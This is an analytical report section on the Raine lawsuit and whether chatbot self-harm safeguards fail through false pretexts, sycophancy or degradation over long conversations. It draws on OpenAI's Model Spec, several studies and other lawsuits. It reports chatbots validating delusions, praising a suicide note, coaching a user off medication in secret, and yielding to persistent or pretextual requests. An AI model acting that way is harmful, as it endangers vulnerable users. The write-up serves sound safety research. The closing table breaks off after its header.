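These figures from Nepal and colleagues don't produce a simple ranking. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral almost at once, but it asked about safety in every reply and returned to outside help in 76% of conversations after the user had changed the subject. It is also unclear how often a chatbot should repeat a referral. Suicide-prevention training recommends finding out what is stopping the person from seeking help, but only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked about that.

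The chatbots that stopped recommending help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). This result most resembles sycophancy, because the chatbot accepts the role of support after the user has said that nobody else will do. The severity of the disclosure made only a modest difference. Chatbots kept recommending help through an average of 3.01 refusals after a passive wish to be dead and 4.27 after a statement of intent.

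In all five product lines that the researchers tested in two versions, the newer version gave up sooner, and in OpenAI's two lines average persistence fell by about half. The researchers can't say why. Developers may have deliberately reduced repetitive referrals, which some researchers consider clinically unhelpful. Nepal and colleagues also cite earlier work in which newer models were less likely to amplify users' psychological vulnerabilities, so lower persistence doesn't necessarily mean the models are less safe overall.

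The simulated user never asked for dangerous information, so the study shows that referrals give way under mild resistance but doesn't show that refusals do. The researchers also tested the models directly, without the instructions and detectors that a consumer product may add, and none of the models was the GPT-4o that Raine used. Still, the results are a reason to doubt any test that stops at the first reply, because all 17 chatbots would have looked equally good on it.

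### A purpose the model cannot check

A chatbot that refused every question whose answer could be put to dangerous use would be little help to nurses, crime writers or worried parents. OpenAI's rules therefore take the user's purpose into account. In the February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to "assume best intentions" when a request is ambiguous. In its shoplifting example, the model should refuse to help someone get away with the crime but should describe common methods to a shopkeeper who wants to prevent it.

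A thief asking about shoplifting can claim to be a shopkeeper. OpenAI acknowledged that people could misuse answers this way and called it "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior", which it would address through its usage policies and possibly action against the account. Nine months later it took much the same position in its answer to the Raines. The policy is reasonable for shoplifting, where the information is mild and the person who lies is not usually the one who gets hurt. But when a suicidal user lies to get information about methods, the information is dangerous and the user is usually the one who gets hurt.

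The model can't verify a user's stated purpose, but it can estimate how likely it is to be true. Suppose 1,000 people say they are asking a sensitive question for a novel, and ten of them are really at risk. Without other information, the chance that a given user is at risk is 1%. Now suppose six of those ten have already told the chatbot they are suicidal, and about ten of the other 990 have said something similar. Of the roughly 16 users who have said this, six are at risk, or nearly 38%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a purpose that is believable from a stranger may not be believable from someone who has just disclosed a suicide plan. Researchers found in 2025 that an earlier disclosure of suicidal intent did not reliably keep chatbots' safeguards active.

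OpenAI had already recognised that users might lie about their purpose when asking for political persuasion. In one example from the same Model Spec, a user describes himself as a 41-year-old father and asks the model to change his political views. Whether or not he is telling the truth, the model should offer general arguments but not persuasion tailored to him, because otherwise "anyone can circumvent the policy by pretending" to be the person they want to manipulate.

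Another rule covers users who want forbidden help for an acceptable goal. The model should decline the forbidden part and help with the goal another way. For example, if a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the model should explain how to appeal. It could help a novelist write about a character's grief and its effect on the family without giving usable details about a method, and most honest writers would lose little as a result.

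The self-harm rule contained no exception for fiction or research. If a model still gives way when someone mentions a novel, one plausible explanation is that it has generalised too far. In training, it would have met many requests on other subjects where a stated purpose properly changed the answer, and it may have learned to defer to stated purposes in general. OpenAI's published rules are not enough to confirm this. In *Raine*, ChatGPT mentioned fiction before the user did, which complicates the explanation further.

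### How OpenAI's rules on self-harm changed

The published texts only partly support the Raines' claim that OpenAI weakened these rules in May 2024 and again in February 2025.

Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT's early guidelines, dated July 2022, called for the chatbot to decline requests for "inappropriate content", such as material promoting hatred or glorifying violence. The complaint reproduces a page that also lists self-harm, defined as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it, and gives "I can't answer that" as a suitable refusal. The Raines read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, with refusals that worked as "hard stops", but the page doesn't go that far. It covers requests for content, and a user who confides that life feels pointless hasn't requested any. It also doesn't require the chatbot to end the conversation.

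But the word "depicts" helps the family's case in a way they don't emphasise. Read literally, it excluded any story that showed a suicide, whatever the user's reason for wanting one. OpenAI's later self-harm rules ban encouraging or enabling self-harm and don't mention depicting it. That change gave more room both to novelists and to people falsely claiming to be novelists.

In the first Model Spec, released in May 2024, OpenAI made it a hard rule that the model must not encourage or enable self-harm. The Raines object to another instruction, that the model "should not change or quit the conversation" about mental health, but this was only a default, and OpenAI followed it with a reminder of the rule. The Raines call the two instructions an "unresolvable contradiction", but they are compatible, because a model can decline to describe a method and keep talking to the person who asked. The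 Raines also claim that OpenAI had abolished refusals, but elsewhere in their complaint they say that the Model Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests".

OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it had not yet used the Model Spec in that form, although it had based parts of it on documents already used for training. OpenAI may therefore have started using the instruction to stay in the conversation before or after publishing it.

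As the Raines say, the February 2025 version did not list self-harm under "disallowed content", but it still banned encouraging or enabling it. The ban was under the heading "Do not encourage self-harm", in the section called "Take extra care in risky situations". The Raines reproduce an image of a different part of that section, about dangers such as gas leaks and chainsaws, and wrongly suggest that only a vague call for caution remained. OpenAI gave the self-harm ban the highest level of authority, the same as the copyright rule that the Raines describe as stricter. The self-harm part also included an example in which a user asks for methods of self-harm and the model declines and gives a crisis line.

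The move may have had a narrower effect. OpenAI stated that the restricted part of its disallowed content had no exceptions for context, such as informational or historical purposes, but it did not say this about the self-harm rule. Restricted content also includes a separate ban on "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that could harm people, which on a natural reading covers suicide methods. So a fictional purpose should not have justified detailed instructions, but a reader has to combine two rules to see that.

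The family's other objections to the February text also go too far:

- They say that OpenAI forbade the model to ask what users intended. The ban exists, but it appears in the rule on illicit behaviour, and it covers questions asked in order to decide whether to refuse. The May 2024 draft told the model to ask for clarification when a request was markedly unclear. A model might still have carried the ban over to self-harm, where asking is often the right thing to do.
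- They say that OpenAI programmed the model to ignore accumulated evidence and assume innocence each time. The text told it to consider context and, where available, the user's history, and to lean towards treating earlier messages as still relevant.
- They say that "assume best intentions" overrode every safety protocol on Raine's last night. OpenAI made that principle subject to its specific limits, which included the self-harm rule. It also told the model to do nothing if two rules of the highest authority conflicted.

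OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presents the revision as a commitment to "intellectual freedom", with guardrails to limit real harm. The Raines point out that their son's use of ChatGPT rose steeply afterwards. The timing is weak evidence that the revision caused the rise, because his use could have risen as his condition got worse. OpenAI also wrote in the document that its released models did not yet fully reflect the revision.

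The worst replies in the complaint broke the rules in the February text of OpenAI's Model Spec. The family says that when ChatGPT answered their son about whether he owed his parents his survival, it followed a formula in the Model Spec by acknowledging his feelings, reassuring him and continuing the conversation. The answer does resemble that formula, but OpenAI also told the model in that passage to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior" and to point people towards help. The self-harm rule also required it to urge immediate help if the user was in imminent danger. ChatGPT seems to have reproduced the warm manner OpenAI wanted without the limits meant to go with it, which suggests that its training failed rather than that it faithfully followed OpenAI's policy.

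The family's argument is stronger when it focuses on the risk of relying on such training. If the model must stay in a conversation about suicide, each further message gives it another chance to make a mistake. But OpenAI's reason for the instruction may not have been commercial. Its example of a violation is a chatbot that says it is uncomfortable and proposes another topic. Saltz and Leibowicz likewise argue that cutting off someone in crisis may itself be harmful. Whether the instruction is defensible or dangerous depends on whether the model keeps refusing the requests it was trained to refuse.

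OpenAI kept the instruction after the lawsuit. The version of 27 October 2025 extended the self-harm rule to cases where context strongly suggests a risk the user hasn't stated (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user mentions losing a job and being unable to pay rent, then asks where to buy an ordinary household item. The model should respond to the possible danger instead of naming a shop. The change makes it harder for the model to treat a question in isolation, but the self-harm rule still doesn't mention fiction or research.

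In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18. It says its safeguards for them call for extra care over suicide, self-harm and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. SQ Magazine reports that the limits apply even when a teenager presents a request as fictional or educational. If so, OpenAI has closed this gap on paper for users it identifies as minors. For adults, and teenagers the system takes for adults, the response still depends on how the model weighs the stated purpose of a request against everything else the user has told it.

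### Yielding to a wish and believing a claim

When a user says that a helpline feels impersonal, or that they would rather keep talking, they are expressing a wish and giving little new information about the danger. A model that becomes more compliant in response is yielding to what the user wants. A user who claims to be writing a novel, however, is making a factual claim that would make the request safer if it were true. A model that believes the claim may be weighing safety correctly but relying on false information.

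Researchers could distinguish sycophancy from acceptance of the user's account by keeping a request the same and varying what surrounds it. If the model gives way when the user expresses disappointment but offers no reason, sycophancy is the more likely cause. If it still refuses a disappointed user but complies when the user calmly states a purpose, it more likely accepted the user's account. Some failures would need neither explanation. Raine allegedly got an answer on 21 March before he had given any reason, and in that case the trained refusal seems never to have taken effect.

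A false purpose can't explain ChatGPT's replies on Raine's last night either. Sycophancy could explain them, and so could safety training too weak to produce a refusal even when the facts were plain. The published excerpts aren't enough to distinguish between the two, but both concern how OpenAI built the model, not how Raine described himself.

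## Do safeguards weaken as a conversation grows longer?

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI's example was that ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

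If safeguards do weaken in this way, a user could get harmful help just by talking to ChatGPT for long enough, without trying to circumvent anything. But OpenAI did not say how often the safeguards fail, which models were affected, or how long a conversation has to be before they weaken. The example is also consistent with safeguards that never weaken. OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the problem "over time", so it knew before August 2025, though not necessarily before Raine's death in April. Whether such knowledge makes a failure legally foreseeable is a separate question.

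### More chances to fail, or a higher chance each time

A safeguard that rarely fails will probably fail at some point if a user gives it enough chances. If the chance of failure is p at every turn, and one turn has no effect on the next, the chance of at least one failure in n turns is

1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is 1%, the chance of at least one failure is 63% after 100 turns and 95% after 300, even though the 300th turn is exactly as safe as the first. A user of such a chatbot might well see a correct referral early and a harmful answer many messages later, as in OpenAI's example.

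Long-conversation degradation means that a safeguard becomes more likely to fail at any given turn as the conversation grows longer. A second chatbot might have a 0.1% chance of failing at the first turn, rising steadily to 1.9% at the hundredth. Its chance of failing at least once in 100 turns is also about 63%.

| Chance of at least one failure | Constant 1% per turn | Rising from 0.1% to 1.9% |
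|---|---|---|
| After 10 turns | 9.6% | 1.8% |
| After 50 turns | 39% | 24% |
| After 100 turns | 63% | 63% |

Since the two chatbots' failure totals match at turn 100, only failure rates by turn can show degradation. Short tests can also mislead, because a developer who stopped after ten turns would conclude that the degrading chatbot was five times as safe as the other.

A developer can fix degradation by getting the model to behave as well at turn 100 as it does at turn 1, but a constant failure rate calls for better behaviour at every turn, or for fewer turns. The two problems are alike when it comes to blame, because neither requires the user to deceive the chatbot.

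Even failure rates by turn can mislead if the user's requests change. Someone whose crisis is deepening might ask nothing dangerous in the first 50 turns and several dangerous things in the next 50. The failure rate would rise even if the model would have answered those requests the same way at the start. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher has to make the same request at different points in a conversation.

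Raine allegedly sent more than 300 messages in a single day near the end of his life. If ChatGPT failed on one message in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in 300 messages would be 26%. The true figure depends on how many of those messages could have led to a harmful response, a number the complaint does not include.

### OpenAI's later figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that the company's latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in a new set of long conversations, built from real-world scenarios chosen because a model was likely to fail in them. OpenAI also compared versions of GPT-5 in long conversations where the user asks for self-harm instructions, and said that the safety of the 3 October version "holds up better". According to a short news item on Aigazine, OpenAI's chart shows the August version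 becoming less safe as chats lengthened, while the October version stayed near 100%. If that description is right, the chart is direct evidence that one model's safeguards weakened as chats grew longer, and that those of a version seven weeks newer hardly did.

The 95% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not say what it is a percentage of. If 95% of the conversations contained no bad reply, that is a strong result on a hard test. If 95% of the replies were acceptable, and failures were independent, a conversation would be more likely than not to include a bad reply by the 14th turn. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the score may depend partly on the grader. OpenAI warns that because it picks difficult cases for such tests, their error rates do not represent ordinary use.

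OpenAI's older tests used fixed dialogues and graded only the model's last reply. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, OpenAI then announced tests that simulate extended conversations. According to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety testing, a realistic but adversarial simulated user responds to whatever the model writes, and OpenAI grades every one of the model's messages. On self-harm, 84.2% of messages from GPT-5.1 Instant complied with OpenAI's policies. The figure rose to 97.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant, then fell to 92.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 91.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI considers the last two largely comparable.

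These scores are averages over all the messages, so they can't show whether failures came early or late, or how many conversations went wrong. If each conversation contained 20 replies, a score of 91.3% would mean an average of 1.7 bad replies per conversation. Nearly every conversation could have one or two bad replies, or every reply could be bad in about one conversation in eleven.

The same four models did slightly worse on OpenAI's separate set of challenging self-harm prompts, scoring from 83.6% to 93.6%. The two tests use different material, and OpenAI built the prompt set around cases its existing models were handling badly, so the lower scores don't show that extended conversations are safer.

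The newsletter writer thezvi objects in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's mental-health scores for that model record only whether a reply violated policy, not whether it helped or harmed the user. A chatbot could follow policy for 100 turns while a lonely user grew more dependent on it, although OpenAI does score emotional reliance separately.

Later in May, OpenAI reported that new training had improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gave no starting figures, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 30% to 45% safe responses, or from 60% to 90%.

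Those tests checked whether the model recognised that something earlier in the conversation had changed the meaning of a later request. This suggests that longer conversations could make a chatbot safer, because a person in crisis usually reveals more as the conversation goes on, and a model that used this information well would become more careful. If safeguards weaken instead, the model becomes less reliable just as the evidence of danger grows stronger.

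The most recent of these results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". It also reports significant gains in conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends. In its multi-turn jailbreak test, an automated attacker adjusts its strategy as it goes, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Even a model with a constant failure rate would score lower as n increased, as the formula above shows. The test therefore measures how well a model withstands repeated attacks, not whether its safeguards weaken as a conversation grows longer.

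OpenAI, the defendant, published all these figures after the Raines sued. They still have some value as evidence, since the company reported declines as well as gains. But none of them shows how often the safeguards of GPT-4o, the model Raine used, failed at different conversation lengths. Saltz and Leibowicz write that AI companies have yet to agree on matters including safeguards for ongoing conversations and ways to measure safety over time.

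### What happens when a user keeps asking

Salmani and Lewis (2026), two researchers at Ontario Tech University, measured safety failures turn by turn in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They tested three models that anyone can download and run: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. They used two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, rated every reply as safe or unsafe.

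In the shorter test, the researchers generated two alternatives for every message on both sides, which produced 2,048 possible conversations from each starting point. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. Exploring every branch of a longer conversation is impractical, so for the longer test they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request. They describe the conversations as 11 and 101 turns deep, but they count each side's messages separately, so the model replies six times in the shorter test and 51 times in the longer one.

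| Model and request | Safe at the 1st reply | Safe at the 6th reply | Safe at the 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The failure rate at a given turn clearly rose, so these results meet the definition of degradation. But most of the decline came early. On average, the models' share of safe replies fell by 47 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, and by only 19 points over the next 45 replies.

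The figures also don't show how the failures built up. If a model gives way once and keeps giving unsafe replies, each one counts as another failure. The failure rate can then climb even if a model that has refused so far is no more likely to give way at the fiftieth reply than at the second. If safe conversations had kept turning unsafe at the pace of the first six replies, almost none would have been left by the 51st, yet about 30% of replies at that point were still safe. Either the models resisted the pressure in some conversations or they sometimes recovered. A more informative measure would be the share of conversations with no earlier failure that fail at each turn.

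Salmani and Lewis checked whether the model's replies got worse only because the simulated user became more aggressive. Between the 30th and 40th messages, the classifier began to rate around half or more of the user's messages as safe, and it did so for much of the remaining conversation. The model's replies kept getting worse, so the bluntness of the latest message can't be the whole explanation. However, a mild follow-up question can still pursue a harmful aim, and the classifier may rate a late reply as more harmful because of the harmful material before it. The researchers did not compare its ratings with those of human reviewers.

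The researchers do not blame length alone for the weakening, because the number of turns, the user's repeated requests and the model's own earlier replies accumulate together as a conversation continues. They describe the study as a proof of concept. It covered two requests, neither about suicide, and tested the models without the detectors that surround a product such as ChatGPT.

Still, the simulated user needed only persistence, not coded prompts or an assumed persona. OpenAI could reasonably call this circumvention when a user has noticed that refusals weaken over time and keeps pushing for that reason. The term fits less well when a person in distress returns to the same subject because they can't stop thinking about it. Both people could send the same messages, and a safeguard that fails about half the time by the sixth reply does not reliably protect either of them.

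### When the danger changes during the conversation

The simulated user in that study wanted the same thing throughout, but someone in a suicidal crisis may move from thinking about death to planning it. A chatbot that handles the first stage well may handle the second badly. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the two stages in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's media and technology regulator.

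The researchers ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each through the public versions of six products: the companion app Replika, Character.AI (with three different characters), and the general chatbots Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A language model played six people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. The person had suicidal thoughts without a plan in half the conversations and with an explicit plan in the other half. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs or taking the place of professional care.

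| Product | Harmful behaviours per conversation: suicidal thoughts | Harmful behaviours per conversation: explicit plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| Replika | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 10.6 | 21.2 |

GPT-5.5 did better when the danger was explicit, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro on the study's measure of frequent harm, while Grok and the companion characters in the table did worse. Recognising the danger was not enough to prevent harm. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, but 82.5% of them contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour.

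Liao and colleagues compared separate conversations of equal length, so they did not measure whether safeguards weaken as a conversation grows longer. But their results show how a change in the user can be mistaken for weakening safeguards. If a user moved from thoughts to plans over a long conversation with Grok, harmful replies would probably become more frequent even if length had no effect. With GPT-5.5, they would probably become less frequent, and the safeguards would seem to strengthen.

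The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have been more sensitive to explicit material in the planning conversations, which could exaggerate the increase in harm for some products. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour but did not check how the model applied them to the transcripts.

### Simulated users and real ones

Researchers can use a simulated user to start the same conversation thousands of times, put different products under the same pressure and continue past the point where a real person would be in danger. They can then establish that a failure can happen and compare how readily it happens, but not how often it happens to real people. A simulated user does not go to sleep, come back the next day in a different mood, or act on an answer. Liao and colleagues chose 20 turns because most of their trial conversations had converged by about the 15th, whereas Raine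 talked to ChatGPT for seven months.

Records of real conversations fill some of that gap. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained the chat histories of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly caused them psychological harm. The histories contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. The median conversation had 14 messages but the mean was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations must account for much of the total.

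The researchers used a language model to label the messages, and its labels matched their own about 78% of the time in a sample they checked. They found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued, on average, more than twice as long as it did after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient.

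Moore and colleagues suggest that safeguards in these areas may degrade over many turns, but their analysis can't confirm it. They used the content of a message to predict how much conversation would follow, and didn't test whether safeguards fail more often as a conversation grows longer. Romantic talk could be linked to longer conversations even if safeguards never weakened, because it may keep people chatting or because people who chat for hours may be more likely to turn to romance.

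The researchers also manually checked 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These failures involved real users, mostly on the same model as Raine, whom no researcher had told to attack the safeguards. But the researchers did not analyze the responses by their position in the conversation. They also recruited people who reported harm and excluded histories with no sign of delusions, so the percentages can't be applied to ChatGPT users in general.

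### Why length might matter

OpenAI's August 2025 statement does not explain why safety training might degrade. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one could operate in the same conversation.

The simplest explanation is that developers train models mainly on short exchanges. Salmani and Lewis argue that most safety training uses single harmful requests and judges each reply in isolation. A model trained this way gets much more practice at refusing an opening request than at refusing the same request after 50 friendly messages. The improvement OpenAI reported in October 2025 would fit this explanation if training on long conversations produced it, but the company does not say which of its changes was responsible.

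Earlier text may also lose its influence. The developer's standing instructions usually come first in the text a chatbot works from, and they become a smaller part of it as the conversation grows. Salmani and Lewis cite research showing that models do not use all parts of a long text equally well, though they did not test whether this caused the failures they saw. The research's title, *Lost in the Middle*, suggests that a disclosure halfway through a conversation may be at least as easily overlooked as instructions at the beginning. The gains OpenAI reported in May 2026 provide some indirect support. If training a model to take account of earlier messages greatly improved its responses, the model had probably been making too little use of them before.

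A model may also imitate itself, because pretraining taught it to continue a text and its own earlier replies are part of that text. Once it has partly conceded, conceding further may be a more natural continuation than refusing. This would explain why the replies in Salmani and Lewis's study kept getting worse as the user's messages became milder. Researchers could test this directly by replacing the model's early concessions with refusals, keeping the user's messages the same, and seeing whether the later replies improved.

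A chatbot's tendency to imitate its own earlier replies could also help a safeguard hold. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help to a user who declined it, and each recommendation may have made the next more likely. Most of the other chatbots stopped much sooner, so an early referral does not reliably lead to later ones.

Over a long conversation, a chatbot may also drift into a role that doesn't fit with firm refusals, such as a devoted friend or romantic partner. This overlaps with sycophancy, but the cause is the role the conversation has created, not just a general tendency to please. Moore and colleagues found that a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so, but that is a rapid response to the user, not necessarily a gradual drift. They also cite experiments by Geng and colleagues,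 in which models gave substantially different answers to questions such as moral dilemmas after ten rounds of discussion. Those experiments rightly compared the same model before and after the discussion, but they measured stated beliefs and the use of software tools, not refusals.

Memory can carry the effects of one conversation into the next. If a chatbot stores in memory that a user likes a certain tone or considers the chatbot a close friend, a new chat may begin with much of the old relationship in place. Users can also carry these effects over themselves. One person in the study by Moore and colleagues asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into several new conversations. Because this user knowingly tried to get past the safeguards, the episode fits OpenAI's idea of circumvention better than most of what the Raines describe.

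A lack of memory can also be dangerous, because a new conversation may begin with no record of an earlier disclosure. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then started another. Its safety summaries are meant to carry over the warning signs without the rest of the relationship. In OpenAI's tests of its work on risk across separate conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases, though OpenAI again gave no starting figure. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary could make ChatGPT too relaxed with someone in danger or too guarded with someone who isn't.

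The published excerpts from Raine's chats do not show which of these mechanisms, if any, affected him. The complaint gives dates for many exchanges but not how far into a conversation they came, and the 300 messages in one day may have been spread over several chats. Changes in what he asked and the purpose he gave explain ChatGPT's replies in the 21 March exchange better than the length of the conversation does. Degradation is a more plausible explanation for the replies on his last night, after months of conversation, but only if ChatGPT would have refused the same messages at the start of a new chat.

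## Do other deaths and injuries fit the circumvention account?

If people in crisis usually got harmful help from ChatGPT by circumventing its safeguards, the other people it allegedly harmed should also have met a refusal and done something to get past it. The question matters beyond *Raine*. In a November 2025 motion, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers for seven other plaintiffs wrote that they expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in every case. Eleven days later, OpenAI pleaded misuse in *Raine*. Nearly everything public about the other cases comes from the plaintiffs' side, and some of it is only their lawyers' summary.

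### Users who said what they intended

Zane Shamblin, 23, died on 25 July 2025, two months after finishing a master's degree in Texas. The Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for his parents, traces his use of ChatGPT from October 2023, when he asked it about coursework. In early 2024, when he mentioned overthinking, it encouraged him to see a therapist. By 2025 it was writing to him in affectionate slang. On 2 June he told it that he had thought of suicide every day for about two months. The conversation lasted almost four hours, and ChatGPT mentioned the crisis line twice.

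His parents allege that ChatGPT then praised him for ignoring their calls and criticised them for asking the police to check on him. But their excerpts also show that on 4 July it offered to help him send his relatives a short message to let them know he was alive, though it also called his isolation a "lifeboat".

On his last night, Shamblin told ChatGPT what he planned, that he had the means with him and that he had written a note. ChatGPT kept talking with him for more than four hours, complimented the note and, by his parents' count, mentioned the crisis line once. Their account of June and July includes no pretext.

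The end of that conversation is especially hard to explain as circumvention. According to the complaint, Shamblin sent much the same farewell at least eight times in the last 17 minutes. ChatGPT answered the first two with affectionate goodbyes, the next five with a notice that a human would help, and the last with another goodbye. Nothing he wrote seems to account for the difference. A safeguard that fails at random on some turns could produce this pattern, but eight messages are too few to tell whether that happened here.

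The notice did not bring anyone either. Shamblin had seen it earlier in July and asked whether ChatGPT could really transfer him to a person. It replied that it could not, and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became heavy. Chatbots describe their own workings unreliably, so the notice may have been a product feature or something the model made up. Either way, OpenAI does not seem to have offered the service described in the notice. A month after Shamblin's death, the company described human review only for users who might harm others.

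The Shamblins attached a transcript of the final conversation to their complaint, so OpenAI has less basis than it had in *Raine* to object that the quotations from that night are selective.

Joshua Enneking, who died in August 2025, allegedly tried to trigger a safeguard. According to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a case summary by his mother's lawyers, ChatGPT had told him that describing an imminent plan would lead to police involvement. He reportedly spent hours describing one on the day he died, but nobody came. The lawyers call this a clear cry for help, which is their inference about his motive. If the sequence of events is right, he was doing roughly the opposite of circumventing a safeguard.

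They also allege that ChatGPT had given Enneking detailed information about a method. They do not say whether it refused at first or what reason he gave for asking, so his case is much better evidence about the last day than about those earlier requests.

The same gap makes it impossible to classify the case of Amaurie Lacey, who died on 2 June 2025 at 17. His father's lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* that ChatGPT made him psychologically dependent on it over several weeks and then gave him explicit instructions. Their summary mentions neither a refusal nor a stated purpose. Lacey may have asked openly, or he may have given a false reason after ChatGPT refused, so his case should not be counted as free of circumvention.

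### Conversations with no refusal to get past

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology marketing director from Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates are suing OpenAI. Adams's estate claims that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's delusions and directed his paranoia towards her, as TechBriefly's *Estate sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother* (2025) reports. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy and that enemies were trying to assassinate him, according to the complaint quoted in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

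What Soelberg told ChatGPT was apparently false, but he believed it, so it was not a pretext. The reports don't describe any request that ChatGPT should have refused, and he needed it to disagree with him. Three of the eight suits in the November motion, brought by Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, also allege delusions, in people who survived. Sycophancy is a much more natural explanation for these cases than circumvention, since agreeing with a user's false belief is close to the definition of sycophancy. Fortune (2025) reports that the seven suits filed on 6 November 2025 accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

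Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after coming off her seizure medication, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a day-by-day plan to stop the drug in about 25 days, told her not to mention it to her doctor, and praised her for declining a blood test that could have revealed it. An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said she had used a model the company has since discontinued. He did not accuse her of misuse in the remarks quoted.

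Wan's parents point out that OpenAI's Model Spec makes the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text a hard rule, whereas users can override its guidance on regulated medical advice. The Raines made a similar comparison for self-harm, which failed because both rules had the same authority, but the comparison holds for medical advice. It also leaves little basis for a circumvention argument, because the rules allow users to override that default.

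Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), claim that ChatGPT drew him "unprompted" into talk about philosophy, from which he came to believe that living meant suffering and that dying would free him. But according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, so some philosophy in reply was to be expected. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Eudaimonia is a basic term of ancient ethics, often translated as "flourishing", so its frequency is weak evidence that the conversation was dangerous.

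The later exchanges are more troubling. In late March, the suit alleges, Habib expressed suicidal thoughts and asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself. It continued the conversation and romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. On 22 April he told it, without disguising his purpose, that he wanted social media posts to appear after his death, and it helped him schedule them.

His case also shows that the problem may not end with GPT-4o. OpenAI removed that model from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, so he was presumably talking to a later one in March and April. By then the company had published its stricter principles for users under 18. If the allegations are true, those measures failed him, but it is unclear whether OpenAI's system had identified him as a minor.

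### How far the comparison goes

Of the seven people in this table, only Raine is clearly known to have given a pretext after meeting resistance.

| Person | What the user told ChatGPT | Safeguard the plaintiffs describe | Pretext |
|---|---|---|---|
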